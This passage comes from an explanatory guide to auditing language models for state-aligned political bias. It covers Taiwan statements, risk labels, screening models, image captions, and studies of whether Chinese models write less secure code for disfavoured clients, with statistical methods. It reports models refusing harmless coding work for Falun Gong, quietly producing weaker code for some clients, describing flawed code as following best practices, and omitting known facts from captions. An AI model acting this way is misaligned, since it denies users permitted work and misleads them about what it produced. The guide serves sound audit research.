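| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Taiwan | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, controls | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The controls rule out a general problem with Simplified characters. The gap is also hard to treat as a sign of Chinese tuning, since the larger gap is in an American model. In a large sample of web pages that mention Taiwan, Ko found phrases typical of Beijing's position 3.7 times as often in Simplified text as in Traditional, so a model could learn the association from ordinary training data. Unlike Bolt, Qwen scored low in every script. Ko tested heavily compressed versions of both models, and the full versions may give different figures.

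The name used in the statement also affects the result. In Simplified Chinese, Bolt accepted that "Taiwan" is part of the People's Republic of China with a probability of 0.91. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", it fell to 0.23. An audit should therefore vary both the script and the name.

Script also complicates a surprising result in Ko's earlier study. DeepSeek's chat model passed five of ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese but only one in English, and other Chinese models showed smaller differences in the same direction. Ko suggested that developers had deliberately optimised the models to spread Beijing's views abroad. But the Chinese questions were in Traditional characters, which few users in mainland China would write. Without a Simplified version, the study can't show that these models give foreigners answers closer to Beijing's position than those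 they give mainland users. In another benchmark that Ko cites, Kimi K3 passed all ten questions in Traditional Chinese and one in Simplified.

### Labels that lean one way

Organisations are more likely to have a model rate applications, route complaints or flag risky customers than to ask it to rule on Taiwan's sovereignty.

Suppose an auditor asks a model to label invented grant applications as "routine" or "high risk". The applications come in 300 pairs, identical except that one is from a Tibetan cultural society and the other from a Breton one. The model gives both applications the same label in 270 pairs. It marks only the Tibetan application as high risk in 24 pairs, and only the Breton one in six. The labels differ in just 10 percent of pairs, but in those pairs the Tibetan application is marked high risk four times as often as the Breton one. If a reference model marks the two about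 equally often when its labels differ, the auditor has good reason to investigate further.

False alarms are most likely to come from a real difference between the cases. A project in Tibet might face travel restrictions or legal risks that a project in Brittany wouldn't. Placing both societies in Canada, with the same budget and activities, removes those differences.

The cut-off between labels can exaggerate a small difference in probability. If every Tibetan application got 0.52 and every Breton one 0.48, a threshold of 0.5 would flag all the Tibetan applications and none of the Breton ones. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* reports that Jev's probabilities on yes-or-no questions rank cases well, but that 0.5 is a poor threshold for them. The auditor should report the probabilities as well as the labels, and use the threshold that the organisation will apply.

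Multiple-choice decisions have a similar problem. The same study found that decision models could put almost all the probability on one passage when more than one was correct. If a model has to choose between two acceptable descriptions of an event and gives the official one a 95 percent probability, it hasn't necessarily rejected the other. Asking about each description separately would show whether it rejects the other.

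### Screening models

Many services use a screening model to check users' posts or another model's output and block whatever it labels unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, an open-weight screening model, includes politically sensitive topics among its categories. Yang and colleagues mention ChineseSafe, a Chinese-language safety benchmark with 205,000 items that also treats political content as a safety category. A model that scores well on such a benchmark may be good at flagging material that a newspaper or human rights group wants to keep.

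Censorship by a screening model can be hard to trace in a larger system. If the model removes a post about a protest before it reaches a translation model, an audit of the translation model alone would miss the removal. The auditor should run lawful political posts through the screening model and record both the verdict and the category it assigns. Equally heated posts about other governments make good controls.

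Screening models will flag some of these posts for ordinary reasons, such as threats, insults or a private address. Removing such details from both the sensitive posts and the controls avoids most false alarms. Even if an operator ignores the political category, the model could still block the same posts under another heading, such as illegal acts. The auditor should therefore compare the total share of posts flagged, with and without the political category.

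### Describing pictures

The study of image models by Yang and colleagues covers 21,708 responses from nine models. The prompts were in Simplified Chinese and English, and each was run three times. The main task was a neutral request to describe one of 200 pictures. For 52 subjects, the researchers also compared responses to a picture with responses to the name alone, for example by asking the model to introduce the Hong Kong activist Agnes Chow. Finally, they altered 14 well-known pictures, reducing some to outlines or silhouettes.

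| Task | Responses | Refused | Official framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe one of 200 pictures | 10,800 | 0.9% | 8.8% |
| Describe a version of 14 well-known pictures | 5,292 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Describe a picture of one of 52 subjects | 2,808 | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Introduce the same subject from its name | 2,808 | 25.0% | 36.5% |

Prompts that only named the subject accounted for 13 percent of the responses but nearly four-fifths of the refusals and over two-fifths of the official framing. This affects the study's most striking result, the shift from refusals to official framing across four generations of Qwen models, because the rates for each generation combine all four tasks. The models rarely refused to describe a picture, so much of the decline in refusals probably came from prompts without one. Someone who wants a model to caption photographs needs the rates for that task alone. The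 four Qwen models also differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture, so the trend may not be due to political tuning alone.

Chinese prompts raised official framing from 5.85 to 15.98 percent across all the models, and every model showed an increase. When Claude Opus 4.7 scored the responses, Chinese models used official framing in 12.89 percent of them and the two other models in 3.98 percent, a ratio of about three to one. When GPT-5.5 scored them, the ratio was 1.6 to one, and the difference between Chinese and other models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

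Human experts also found official framing hard to judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among three experts was 0.97 for refusals but 0.39 for framing. Both LLM judges found fewer than half of the framing cases that at least two of the three experts had identified, so the true rates of framing may be considerably higher than the measured ones. Searching for key phrases would miss far more, since a search designed to find refusals caught 73 percent of them but only 4.6 percent of the official framing.

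An auditor can use the same basic test for image description, with a list of facts for each picture and harmless pictures as controls. The most common false alarm occurs when a model doesn't recognise the scene. A column of tanks on a wide avenue can look like a parade to anyone who doesn't know about the Tiananmen crackdown. A photograph of tanks in another capital during a coup makes a good control, because a model that calls both scenes parades may just be bad at interpreting pictures of tanks.

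The auditor should also ask, in a separate conversation, what event the picture shows. If the model names the crackdown in its answer but describes a parade in the caption, it had the information and left it out. The silhouettes offer some evidence that recognizing the image affects the response. One made from a photograph of the 1989 hunger strike produced official framing in 9 of 54 responses, while silhouettes of a cat, a child and a formal portrait produced none.

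## Testing code

Three companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure programs for clients the Chinese government dislikes, but an independent attempt to repeat the first of these results failed. An audit of code has to test separately whether the model refuses to write a program and whether any program it does write is less secure than it would have been for another client.

### Why refusals and security need separate scores

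A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent. Suppose note 512 in a private notes app belongs to a user called Mei. When someone requests it, the app should check that the request comes from Mei. If the model writes the app without that check, the app will still work in a demonstration, but any user can read Mei's note by typing its number. Such a flaw, like an omission from a summary, is harder to notice than a refusal.

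Refusals also affect the security results, because an auditor can only score programs that the model agreed to write. In an invented example, a model writes all 100 programs that a neutral client requests, and 19 of them are insecure. When a Falun Gong organisation makes the same requests, the model refuses 45 and writes 55, of which 11 are insecure. The share of insecure programs is almost the same, at 19 and 20 percent, but the neutral client gets 81 secure programs and the Falun Gong organisation gets 44.

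The 20 percent could also be misleading. If the model refused mostly the difficult requests, such as payment systems, the remaining programs were easier to write securely. A similar rate of flaws would then mean that quality had declined. The auditor should compare security task by task, and report both the refusal rate and the share of all requests that produced a secure program.

### One task, different clients

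The companies all kept the coding task fixed and changed a phrase naming the client in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. One such prompt begins "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and continues with "for a financial institution" and "based in Tibet". The request, perhaps for a script that processes PayPal payments, is the same for every client, and there is no reason for the script to be less secure when the client is in Tibet.

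CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of the full version of DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly to avoid any filters on DeepSeek's servers. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes tests by the company Hirundo on a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder.

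| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Luria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| Coding tasks | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| Client descriptions | 121 | 27, plus five longer descriptions of the user | 5 |
| Size | 30,250 requests per model | 3,389 runs, 1,016 of them scored | 190 apps per client in the main test |
| Scoring | LLM judge | Several methods, including a code scanner | Attacks on the running app |

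### Refusals to write the program

CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning before refusing. The refusals are good evidence of state-aligned censorship because the task was harmless, Western models almost always wrote the code, and the refusals matched China's political ban. They must come from the weights, since no company filter was involved.

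R1 flatly refused to work for only two of the regions and causes tested, Falun Gong and the Islamic State, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*. It refused 61 percent of requests for the Islamic State, but Western models won't help that group either. CrowdStrike had given the newspaper some results in September 2025, two months before publishing its own account.

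Booz Allen wrote 20 prompts requesting software for American government agencies and similar users. Some of the prompts involved China and others involved Russia. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports average refusal rates on the China-related tasks of 80 percent for MiniMax, 54 percent for Qwen3-Coder, 32 percent for Kimi, 8 percent for DeepSeek and 2 percent for Claude.

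These rates don't fit another claim in the same study. According to the technical appendix, every Chinese developer's model refused the China version and complied with the Russia version "in all cases". If so, each model would have refused 100 percent of the China prompts, or 55 percent of the whole published list, which has 11 prompts about China and nine about Russia. DeepSeek's rate of 8 percent is far below both figures. Booz Allen doesn't publish separate rates for the two versions, so readers can't check how selective the refusals were.

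The published list also lacks Russian counterparts for the two China prompts most directly about dissent. One is for an app for Chinese whistleblowers in contact with an American agency, and the other is for secure communications for Uyghurs abroad who are documenting human rights abuses. Natural counterparts would be an app for Russian whistleblowers and one for Chechens abroad.

Most of the other nine pairs involve weapons or military operations, such as reviewing the targeting software of an American weapon for use against Chinese forces. A model might refuse that kind of work for anyone. In one test, MiniMax cited a rule against assisting with "military or warfare activities" in its reasoning, but then wrote the code. Its 80 percent refusal rate could therefore at least partly reflect a general ban on military work. A separate refusal rate for the Russian versions could show whether it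 does.

### CrowdStrike's evidence on security

CrowdStrike judged 19 percent of R1's programs vulnerable when the prompt named no client. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50 percent. Industrial control systems run equipment in places like factories and power stations. CrowdStrike also reports that mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code.

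One of its examples is a PHP script for PayPal payments. With no client named, R1 wrote a secure version. When the client was a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the code, handled users' data unsafely and produced code that wasn't valid PHP. It still described the script as following "PayPal's best practices".

In a follow-up test, the researchers combined several political triggers in a request for a Uyghur community website. R1 built an attractive site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but no working login checks, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. Every run produced severe flaws, and 35 percent stored passwords with weak protection or none. The websites R1 built for a football fan club had milder flaws. However, the researchers designed the Uyghur prompt to provoke bad behaviour, and they don't say how many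 times they ran either request.

In the Lawfare column *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects that CrowdStrike may have picked out its most extreme results. The company tested 121 client descriptions but reports an exact vulnerability rate for only one of the political ones. It reports none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet outside industrial control systems, and Uren assumes those rates were less bad. The objection is fair, since the highest of many rates will look striking partly by chance.

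The choice of baseline also exaggerates the effect of mentioning Tibet. The 19 percent baseline comes from prompts that name no client, but the Tibet prompt also mentions an industrial control system. In the figures given to the Washington Post, 22.8 percent of programs for industrial control systems were flawed when the request named no political group. If both figures come from the same tests, mentioning Tibet raised the rate by 4.4 points rather than 8.2.

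R1's code was worst for the Islamic State, with flaws in 42.1 percent of programs for industrial control systems. CrowdStrike had included this group as a comparison, and the result suggests that Chinese political training may not fully explain the flaws. R1 may write worse code for any client that its training text describes as dangerous or criminal. Chinese political training could still explain why Falun Gong falls into that category.

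Knowing how Western models' code changed for the same clients would help separate the two. CrowdStrike publishes these models' baseline rates, and Uren notes that one Western open model had a rate of 16 percent. But the four-cell comparison is missing their rates for Tibet and Falun Gong.

### An attempt to repeat the result

The most detailed independent check is a forum post by gersonkroiz, *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. The author and a collaborator, Aditya Singh, tried four approaches as part of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers:

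1. They gave R1 20 coding tasks with two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control, ran each combination five times and had an LLM judge score the code from 1 to 5.
2. They replaced the general score with a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a form.
3. They tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general.
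4. They ran the two triggers and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark that checks code with scanning software instead of an LLM judge.

None of the security tests showed a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control, and R1 solved the general programming problems normally. In one part of the programming test, the prompt described an engineering company that promoted Falun Gong ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. R1 still did the work, and started refusing only when the prompt also described the company as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

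This failure makes a large, easily reproduced effect less likely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The test most like CrowdStrike's had only 100 programs per client description, too few to detect an eight-point difference reliably. The judge also rated 85 percent of R1's programs vulnerable with no trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. gersonkroiz acknowledges that the pair had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details needed to copy its experiment exactly.

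### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

For its main result, Booz Allen's report compares code written for no particular client with code written for a US federal agency. When the client was a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent, MiniMax's by 20 percent, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's by 5 percent, while Kimi's didn't change and Claude's fell by 18 percent. Kimi also had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, as Help Net Security points out, so a model's Chinese origin doesn't determine how secure its code will be.

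The 130 percent increase is hard to interpret because it is a change in a score, and Booz Allen doesn't publish the score's formula or a margin of error. If a model's programs averaged one flaw for the neutral client and 2.3 for the agency, for example, the increase would be 130 percent. A few programs with many flaws could raise the average that much. The figure can't be compared with CrowdStrike's 27.2 percent because it doesn't measure the share of programs with flaws.

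The amount of missing data is a bigger problem. The appendix reports 3,389 runs but says that only 1,016 received a vulnerability score because of refusals, which leaves out 70 percent. Yet on average, the five models refused only about 35 percent of the prompts designed to provoke refusals. Unless most of the runs came from the models that refuse most often, many runs must have gone unscored for some other reason. Without the number of scored programs for each model and client, readers can't tell whether the two sides of the comparison include the same tasks.

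Booz Allen's test plan had good controls. The clients included a Chinese central government agency, a restaurant, a photographer and a football fan club, but the company published no vulnerability scores for any of them. If Qwen's score also doubled for the Chinese agency, the likely cause would be something about government software rather than bias against the United States.

Some of the longer descriptions of the user have a different fault. The neutral one tells the model only that it is a senior software engineer. The American one says that it works for a defence contractor, its code must meet named security standards and it takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". A difference in results between these two prompts could come from the security instructions. Comparing the American description with the Chinese one is fairer because both mention security reviews and standards. This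 fault doesn't affect the 130 percent figure, which according to the chart comes from the short phrase about a federal agency.

### Hirundo's attacks on finished apps

Hirundo repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, which had to let users sign up, log in and store a secret. The task comes from BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs each finished app and attacks it with ready-made exploits. Luria counted an app as hackable if at least one attack succeeded, and separately counted apps that let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets.

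The company's post mostly gives relative increases, such as "19% more likely". The actual rates appear in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community:

| Comparison | Politically sensitive client | Comparison client |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US or Chinese defence contractor | 70% | 59% |
| Leaks secrets: Hong Kong democracy group or neutral client | Nearly half | About a third |
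| Hackable, with security instructions: US defence contractor or neutral client | 74% | 59% |

According to Hirundo's own statistical tests, none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. The comparison of the two defence contractors is the best in any of the three studies, because the organisations are of the same kind and only the country differs. The Hong Kong group should also have been compared with a democracy group from somewhere else, such as Belarus, because a model might associate activists anywhere with hurried volunteer projects.

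However, Hirundo chose this task from a sample of 11 because it had the clearest gap. One of the 11 would have the largest gap by chance even if the client made no difference to any of them. If the published rates include the apps used to choose the task, they probably overstate the effect. If Hirundo built new apps after choosing the task, the rates may be accurate for that task, but they don't measure how often the problem occurs in programming generally.

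The rows of the table also differ in the pair of clients, the measure or the instructions. Several other combinations were possible, and a reader can't tell how unusual these three are without seeing the rest. Hirundo compared Qwen only with its own modified version of Qwen, which tests the cause of the gap but not whether other developers' models show it too. Another developer's model might also have written weaker code for a US defence contractor.

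Even the apps for the Chinese contractor were hackable 59 percent of the time. Uren (2026) observes in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that anyone planning to use this model's code would need other security checks anyway.

### Judges, scanners and attacks

The measured rate of insecure code depends heavily on who or what scores it. CrowdStrike's judge found flaws in 19 percent of R1's programs when no client was named, while the judge in the failed replication found them in 85 percent. The tasks also differed, so the judges may not account for the whole gap. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) used Claude Code to review automation scripts from three AI platforms and found vulnerabilities in every script. If a measure fails nearly all code, it can't show whether one client gets worse code than another.

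**An LLM judge** can assess code in any programming language, including code that doesn't run, and can detect omissions. CrowdStrike checked its judge by having a person score 85 randomly chosen programs with the same criteria, and found the judge 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. That is reasonable, but the auditor also needs to know whether the judge makes the same errors for every client. A program for a Uyghur group may have the group's name in its page titles and comments, which could affect the score. Replacing all such names with a neutral one before scoring removes this risk. Asking the judge specific questions about each task, as in the failed replication, also leaves less to its discretion than asking for a score from 1 to 5.

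**A code scanner** searches a program for known dangerous patterns without running it. It applies the same rules whoever the client is, so it is well suited to comparisons. It is less reliable at detecting missing protections. A scanner can easily find a password written into the code, but it may miss the absence of a login check on an administrator's page, which was the main flaw in the Uyghur website. Booz Allen reports that standard scanners missed many of the exploitable flaws in the Chinese models' code. Longer programs give a scanner more lines to flag, so the auditor should record each program's length.

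**An attack on the running program** gives the strongest evidence of a flaw, because the attacker reads the secret or gets past the login. But this test only finds flaws for which someone has written an attack, and it needs a program that runs. An LLM judge would rate the broken PayPal script from CrowdStrike's example as severely flawed, but an attacker might find nothing to exploit.

This last limitation can distort comparisons between clients. An app that never starts can't be hacked, so a model that writes more working apps for one client may also appear to write more hackable apps for that client. BaxBench's own ranking counts only apps that pass a full functional test. Luria tested every app that ran, because the stricter rule would have excluded most of this small model's apps. Either rule is defensible, but the auditor should report how many apps worked for each client.

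In another part of Booz Allen's plan, researchers planted ten vulnerabilities in a program of about 700 lines and asked the models to find them. Because the auditor already knows the flaws, they only need to count how many the model finds for each client. This tests only code review, and a model could be politically biased when reviewing code but not when writing it, or vice versa.

If the budget allows, it is best to score the same programs with all three methods. If a gap appears only in the LLM judge's scores, the judge is a likely source of it. If a gap appears only in the attack results, the flaws may be of a kind that scanners miss, and a programmer should read some of the affected code to see what changed.

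### Other reasons why the client might matter

A model's output can depend on details that a human programmer would ignore, so changing the client in the prompt can change the code the model writes, even if nobody trained it to favour or punish anyone.

One possible reason is that some clients make the request confusing. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models wrote more vulnerable code as prompts became less clear, complete and consistent. A spiritual movement is an unusual client for a heavy machinery control system, and a reasoning model may spend its effort working out how the two are connected. A Slashdot commenter suggested that a member of the Monty Python film crew might cause the same problem.

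The length of the added phrase is a less likely reason. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) studied how surrounding code affects the security of the code a model writes. Adding certain example code worsened one measure by 4.8 percentage points, while irrelevant code of the same length in the same position worsened it by only 0.6 points. The study didn't test client descriptions, but auditors can likewise replace them with irrelevant text of the same length, as they can with suspect passages in a translation.

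Training data could also be responsible. The Washington Post's report mentions that code from regions such as Tibet may be lower in quality than code from the United States, or written by less experienced developers. In that case, Tibetan users would still get worse programs, but political training would not be the cause.

The type of client can also suggest that different software is needed. For a defence contractor, a model might add user roles, activity logs and file exports that nobody requested, and each extra feature adds another chance of a mistake. For a fan club, it might write something short and simple. The following controls help distinguish these explanations from a political one.

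| Possible reason | Control | Result that would support this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of wording alters the code | Several harmless clients, such as a restaurant and a chess club | The harmless clients differ from each other as much as from the sensitive one |
| The client makes the request confusing | An odd but harmless client, such as a control system run by a film crew | The film crew's code is equally insecure |
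| The training data has little good code from the region | An uncontroversial region with few programmers, such as Bhutan | Code for Bhutan is as insecure as code for Tibet |
| The kind of organisation implies different software | The same organisation in several countries | US, Chinese and Brazilian contractors all get less secure code than a fan club |
| The model reacts to any client described as dangerous | A violent group that many governments condemn | Both the audited model and the reference model write worse code for that group |

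Hirundo already has the data for the first of these checks. Its neutral group combines 190 apps built with no client named and 190 built for a football fan club. If those two halves differed by several points, an 11-point gap between the contractors would be less impressive.

Client descriptions don't always affect code security. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5 various demographic descriptions of the user. A scanner flagged 916 issues in GPT-OSS-120B's 16,117 valid responses. The count ranged from 34 to 71 per description and was 48 for the neutral version. The researchers found no systematic pattern for either model. But the descriptions were of ordinary people, not political organisations, and all but eight of the issues flagged in GPT-OSS-120B's code were minor. The scanner might also have missed more serious flaws,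 such as the lack of a login check.

However, the counts ranged from 34 to 71 issues, with 48 for the neutral version, which shows the risk of testing only one description. An auditor who compared only the description with 71 issues to the neutral version would have found 48 percent more issues, about the same relative increase as CrowdStrike reported for Tibet.

### Commercial interests and outside checks

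All three companies could benefit from reporting a large effect. CrowdStrike sells security software and ends its article by inviting readers to try it. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and technology services to the US government, and its report recommends banning Chinese models from government systems and critical infrastructure. Hirundo modifies models for organisations that run them, and it presents its modified Qwen as the solution to the problem it measured. Each company also decided which results to publish, though these interests don't make the measurements wrong.

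Luria cites the two earlier studies as evidence of the same problem, and Booz Allen considers its findings consistent with other research. But CrowdStrike's and Booz Allen's results differ for American clients. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, the most secure code in CrowdStrike's tests was for projects in the United States. Booz Allen and Hirundo found that Qwen's code was less secure for American government or defence clients. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have trained their models differently, or the type of client may matter more than the country. The three studies used different models, clients and measures, so they aren't replications of each other.

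None of the three companies claims to have proved that a developer deliberately made its model write insecure code. CrowdStrike thinks this is unlikely and suspects the insecure code is an unintended side effect of political training. Booz Allen says it has no proof of intent, and Hirundo says it can't tell from its study.

DeepSeek had not answered the Washington Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware covered the story. By 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no response from the Qwen team to Hirundo's results and no third-party replication.

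Replicating Hirundo's test should be fairly easy, because the Qwen model and BaxBench are both public and Luria lists the clients. A new team could run all 11 tasks, add a contractor from a third country and run the same test on another developer's model. If Qwen's code, but not the other model's, were less secure for the American contractor across most of the tasks, the case for a political effect would be much stronger.

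## Judging whether a difference is real

Because a model's output varies, two clients would rarely get the same number of insecure programs even if the model treated them identically. The auditor has to work out whether a gap is larger than this variation would usually produce. For example, in CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1, 19 percent of programs were vulnerable when the prompt named no client, compared with 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

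CrowdStrike doesn't publish the number of programs behind each figure. It ran each of 50 tasks five times per client description, so the calculations here assume 250 programs for each. The Tibet figure fits this assumption, since 27.2 percent is exactly 68 of 250.

### What chance alone could produce

If the client made no difference, the best estimate of the rate for both groups would be their average, 23.1 percent. The standard error measures how much the gap between the groups would typically vary by chance:

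SE = √[0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)] = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

The observed gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 times the standard error, a ratio called z. If the client had no effect, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur in about 3 percent of experiments. The p-value is therefore about 0.03, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

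The Tibet result passes that test, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.8 to 15.6 points, so the effect could be anything from trivial to a near doubling of the rate of insecure code.

### Allowing for 120 comparisons

CrowdStrike tested 121 client descriptions, which gives 120 comparisons if one was the baseline. Even if no description had any effect, about six comparisons (5 percent) would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance, about three showing less secure code and three showing more secure code. These false positives might also occur together, because all the comparisons use the same baseline. If R1 happened to write unusually secure code in the baseline runs, many clients would appear to get less secure code.

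The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, and the p-value for the Tibet result is far above it.

*evalci* (2026) describes software that applies either of two less strict corrections to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. Holm's method tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/120, the next against 0.05/119, and so on. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts, so it becomes more lenient when many p-values are small. The Tibet result would pass the Benjamini-Hochberg test only if roughly 70 of the 120 comparisons had p-values of 0.03 or less.

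None of this refutes CrowdStrike's study. The company reports statistically significant differences for several descriptions, but it hasn't published all the rates or explained which tests it used. If 40 descriptions had passed the 0.05 threshold, and nearly all of them were politically sensitive, chance would be a poor explanation. A full table of rates would also show whether Uren is right to suspect that the published examples are the most extreme ones.

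### How many programs are enough

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80 percent. The number of programs needed for each client is approximately:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates, a is the z value that the result must exceed, and b is 0.84 for 80 percent power. With rates of 19 and 27.2 percent and a threshold of 0.05, a is 1.96 and n is about 410. With the Bonferroni threshold, a rises to 3.53 and n to about 1,000.

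With 250 programs per client, a test would detect a real gap of 8.2 points only 59 percent of the time at the ordinary significance threshold and about 9 percent of the time at the corrected one. Failing the corrected test is therefore very weak evidence that R1 treats the clients equally. The failed replication's main test had 100 programs per client, so it would have had only a 28 percent chance of detecting CrowdStrike's gap at the ordinary threshold.

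Statistically significant differences from small samples also tend to be exaggerated. With 250 programs per client and a baseline of 19 percent, a gap has to reach about 14 percentage points to pass the corrected threshold. If the true gap were 8 points, every experiment that found a significant increase would overstate it.

### A different baseline, or fewer independent results

The gap is 4.4 points, with p about 0.26, when compared with the 22.8 percent that Tom's Hardware gives for industrial control systems with no political group named. A gap that small could easily be chance, and detecting it with 80 percent power would take about 1,500 programs per client.

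Pooling several neutral clients into one baseline would have the opposite effect. If CrowdStrike's 19 percent came from 20 neutral descriptions and 5,000 programs, the baseline would be much more precise, and p would fall to about 0.001. But pooling makes sense only if the neutral clients have similar rates, and the higher figure for industrial control systems suggests they may not.

The calculations so far treat all 250 programs as independent, but five programs for the same task are likely to resemble each other. If R1 made the same mistake in all five, they would provide no more information than one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered data, and for paired comparisons, in which both groups receive the same questions.

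CrowdStrike used the same 50 tasks for every client, so it can compare the clients task by task. For each task, the auditor subtracts the baseline share of insecure programs from the Tibet share. The average of the 50 differences is still 8.2 points, but the standard error now depends on how much they vary:

SE = s / √50

If the standard deviation of the differences, s, is 20 points, the standard error is 2.8 points and p is about 0.006. If s is 40 points because the trigger makes some tasks much worse and others better, the standard error is 5.7 points and p is about 0.15. Accounting for repeated tasks could therefore strengthen or weaken the result, and only CrowdStrike has the data to determine which.

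An auditor with a limited budget has to choose between more tasks and more runs of each task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging over more runs can then make a test much more sensitive, but it doesn't make a set of 50 tasks more representative of programming in general.

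### Planning the comparison

The easiest way to reduce the number of comparisons is to name the main one before running the model. If CrowdStrike had first published a plan that named industrial control systems in Tibet as its main test, with a specified baseline, the Tibet result would not have needed a correction for the other 119 comparisons. An auditor can still examine the other comparisons, but should report them as leads to follow up.

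Grouping related triggers also helps. Suppose an auditor describes ten kinds of organisation, each with and without the words "based in Tibet", and gets 250 programs for each description. If the average rates are 27.2 and 22.8 percent, the p-value is about 0.0003 before allowing for repeated tasks. With only one kind of organisation, the same 4.4-point gap gave a p-value of 0.26. CrowdStrike's statement that mentioning Tibet led to significantly less secure code may be based on a grouping like this.

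A statistical model can handle tasks and groups together. In a simple version, p is the probability that a program is insecure:

log[p / (1 − p)] = baseline + task effect + trigger effect

The task effect accounts for some tasks being harder than others. The auditor can also let the trigger effect vary by task, and treat Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong as members of one group. This pulls extreme estimates based on little data towards the group's average. HiBayES, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, fits such models to repeated runs nested within tasks and subject areas.

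An auditor can also split the baseline runs in two and compare the halves to see how much the results vary when nothing important has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this a null test. Its method also includes known effects that the test should detect, and sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. Without that limit, an auditor can't tell whether there is no meaningful effect or too little data to detect one.

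Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) used a similar check in *Poli-Bias*. They gave seven open-weight models legal scenarios about international conflicts and swapped the aggressor and the victim. An LLM judge scored the inconsistency between the two answers from 0 to 15. Just rewording the opening sentence also produced substantial inconsistency. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points for pairs in conflict or political tension, and 0.57 for fictional or uncontested pairs.

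Finally, the auditor should check any striking result on new tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Running the same 50 tasks again can confirm only how the model performs on those tasks. A company that wants to know whether R1 will write insecure code for its Tibetan clients needs evidence about the wider population.

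### Refusals as missing data

Dropping refusals before scoring security can create a gap where quality hasn't changed, or hide one where it has. In this invented example, the model refuses 80 of the sensitive client's 100 hard requests and writes everything else:

| Insecure programs (invented) | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All programs written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral client | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
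| Sensitive client | 15 of 100 (15%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 25 of 120 (21%) |

The sensitive client gets worse code on both kinds of task, yet its overall rate looks better because the model refused most of the hard tasks. If the model had refused mostly easy tasks instead, the overall rate would have looked worse even with no change in quality.

Comparing the clients separately on easy and hard tasks solves the problem in this example. In a real audit, refusals may depend on something the auditor hasn't measured, so it helps to calculate the lowest and highest possible rates of insecure code. R1 refused 45 percent of requests for Falun Gong. Suppose 25 percent of the programs it did write were insecure. If all the refused programs would have been secure, the rate across all requests would be 14 percent. If they would all have been insecure, it would be 59 percent. This range is too wide to show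 whether R1 writes worse code for Falun Gong.

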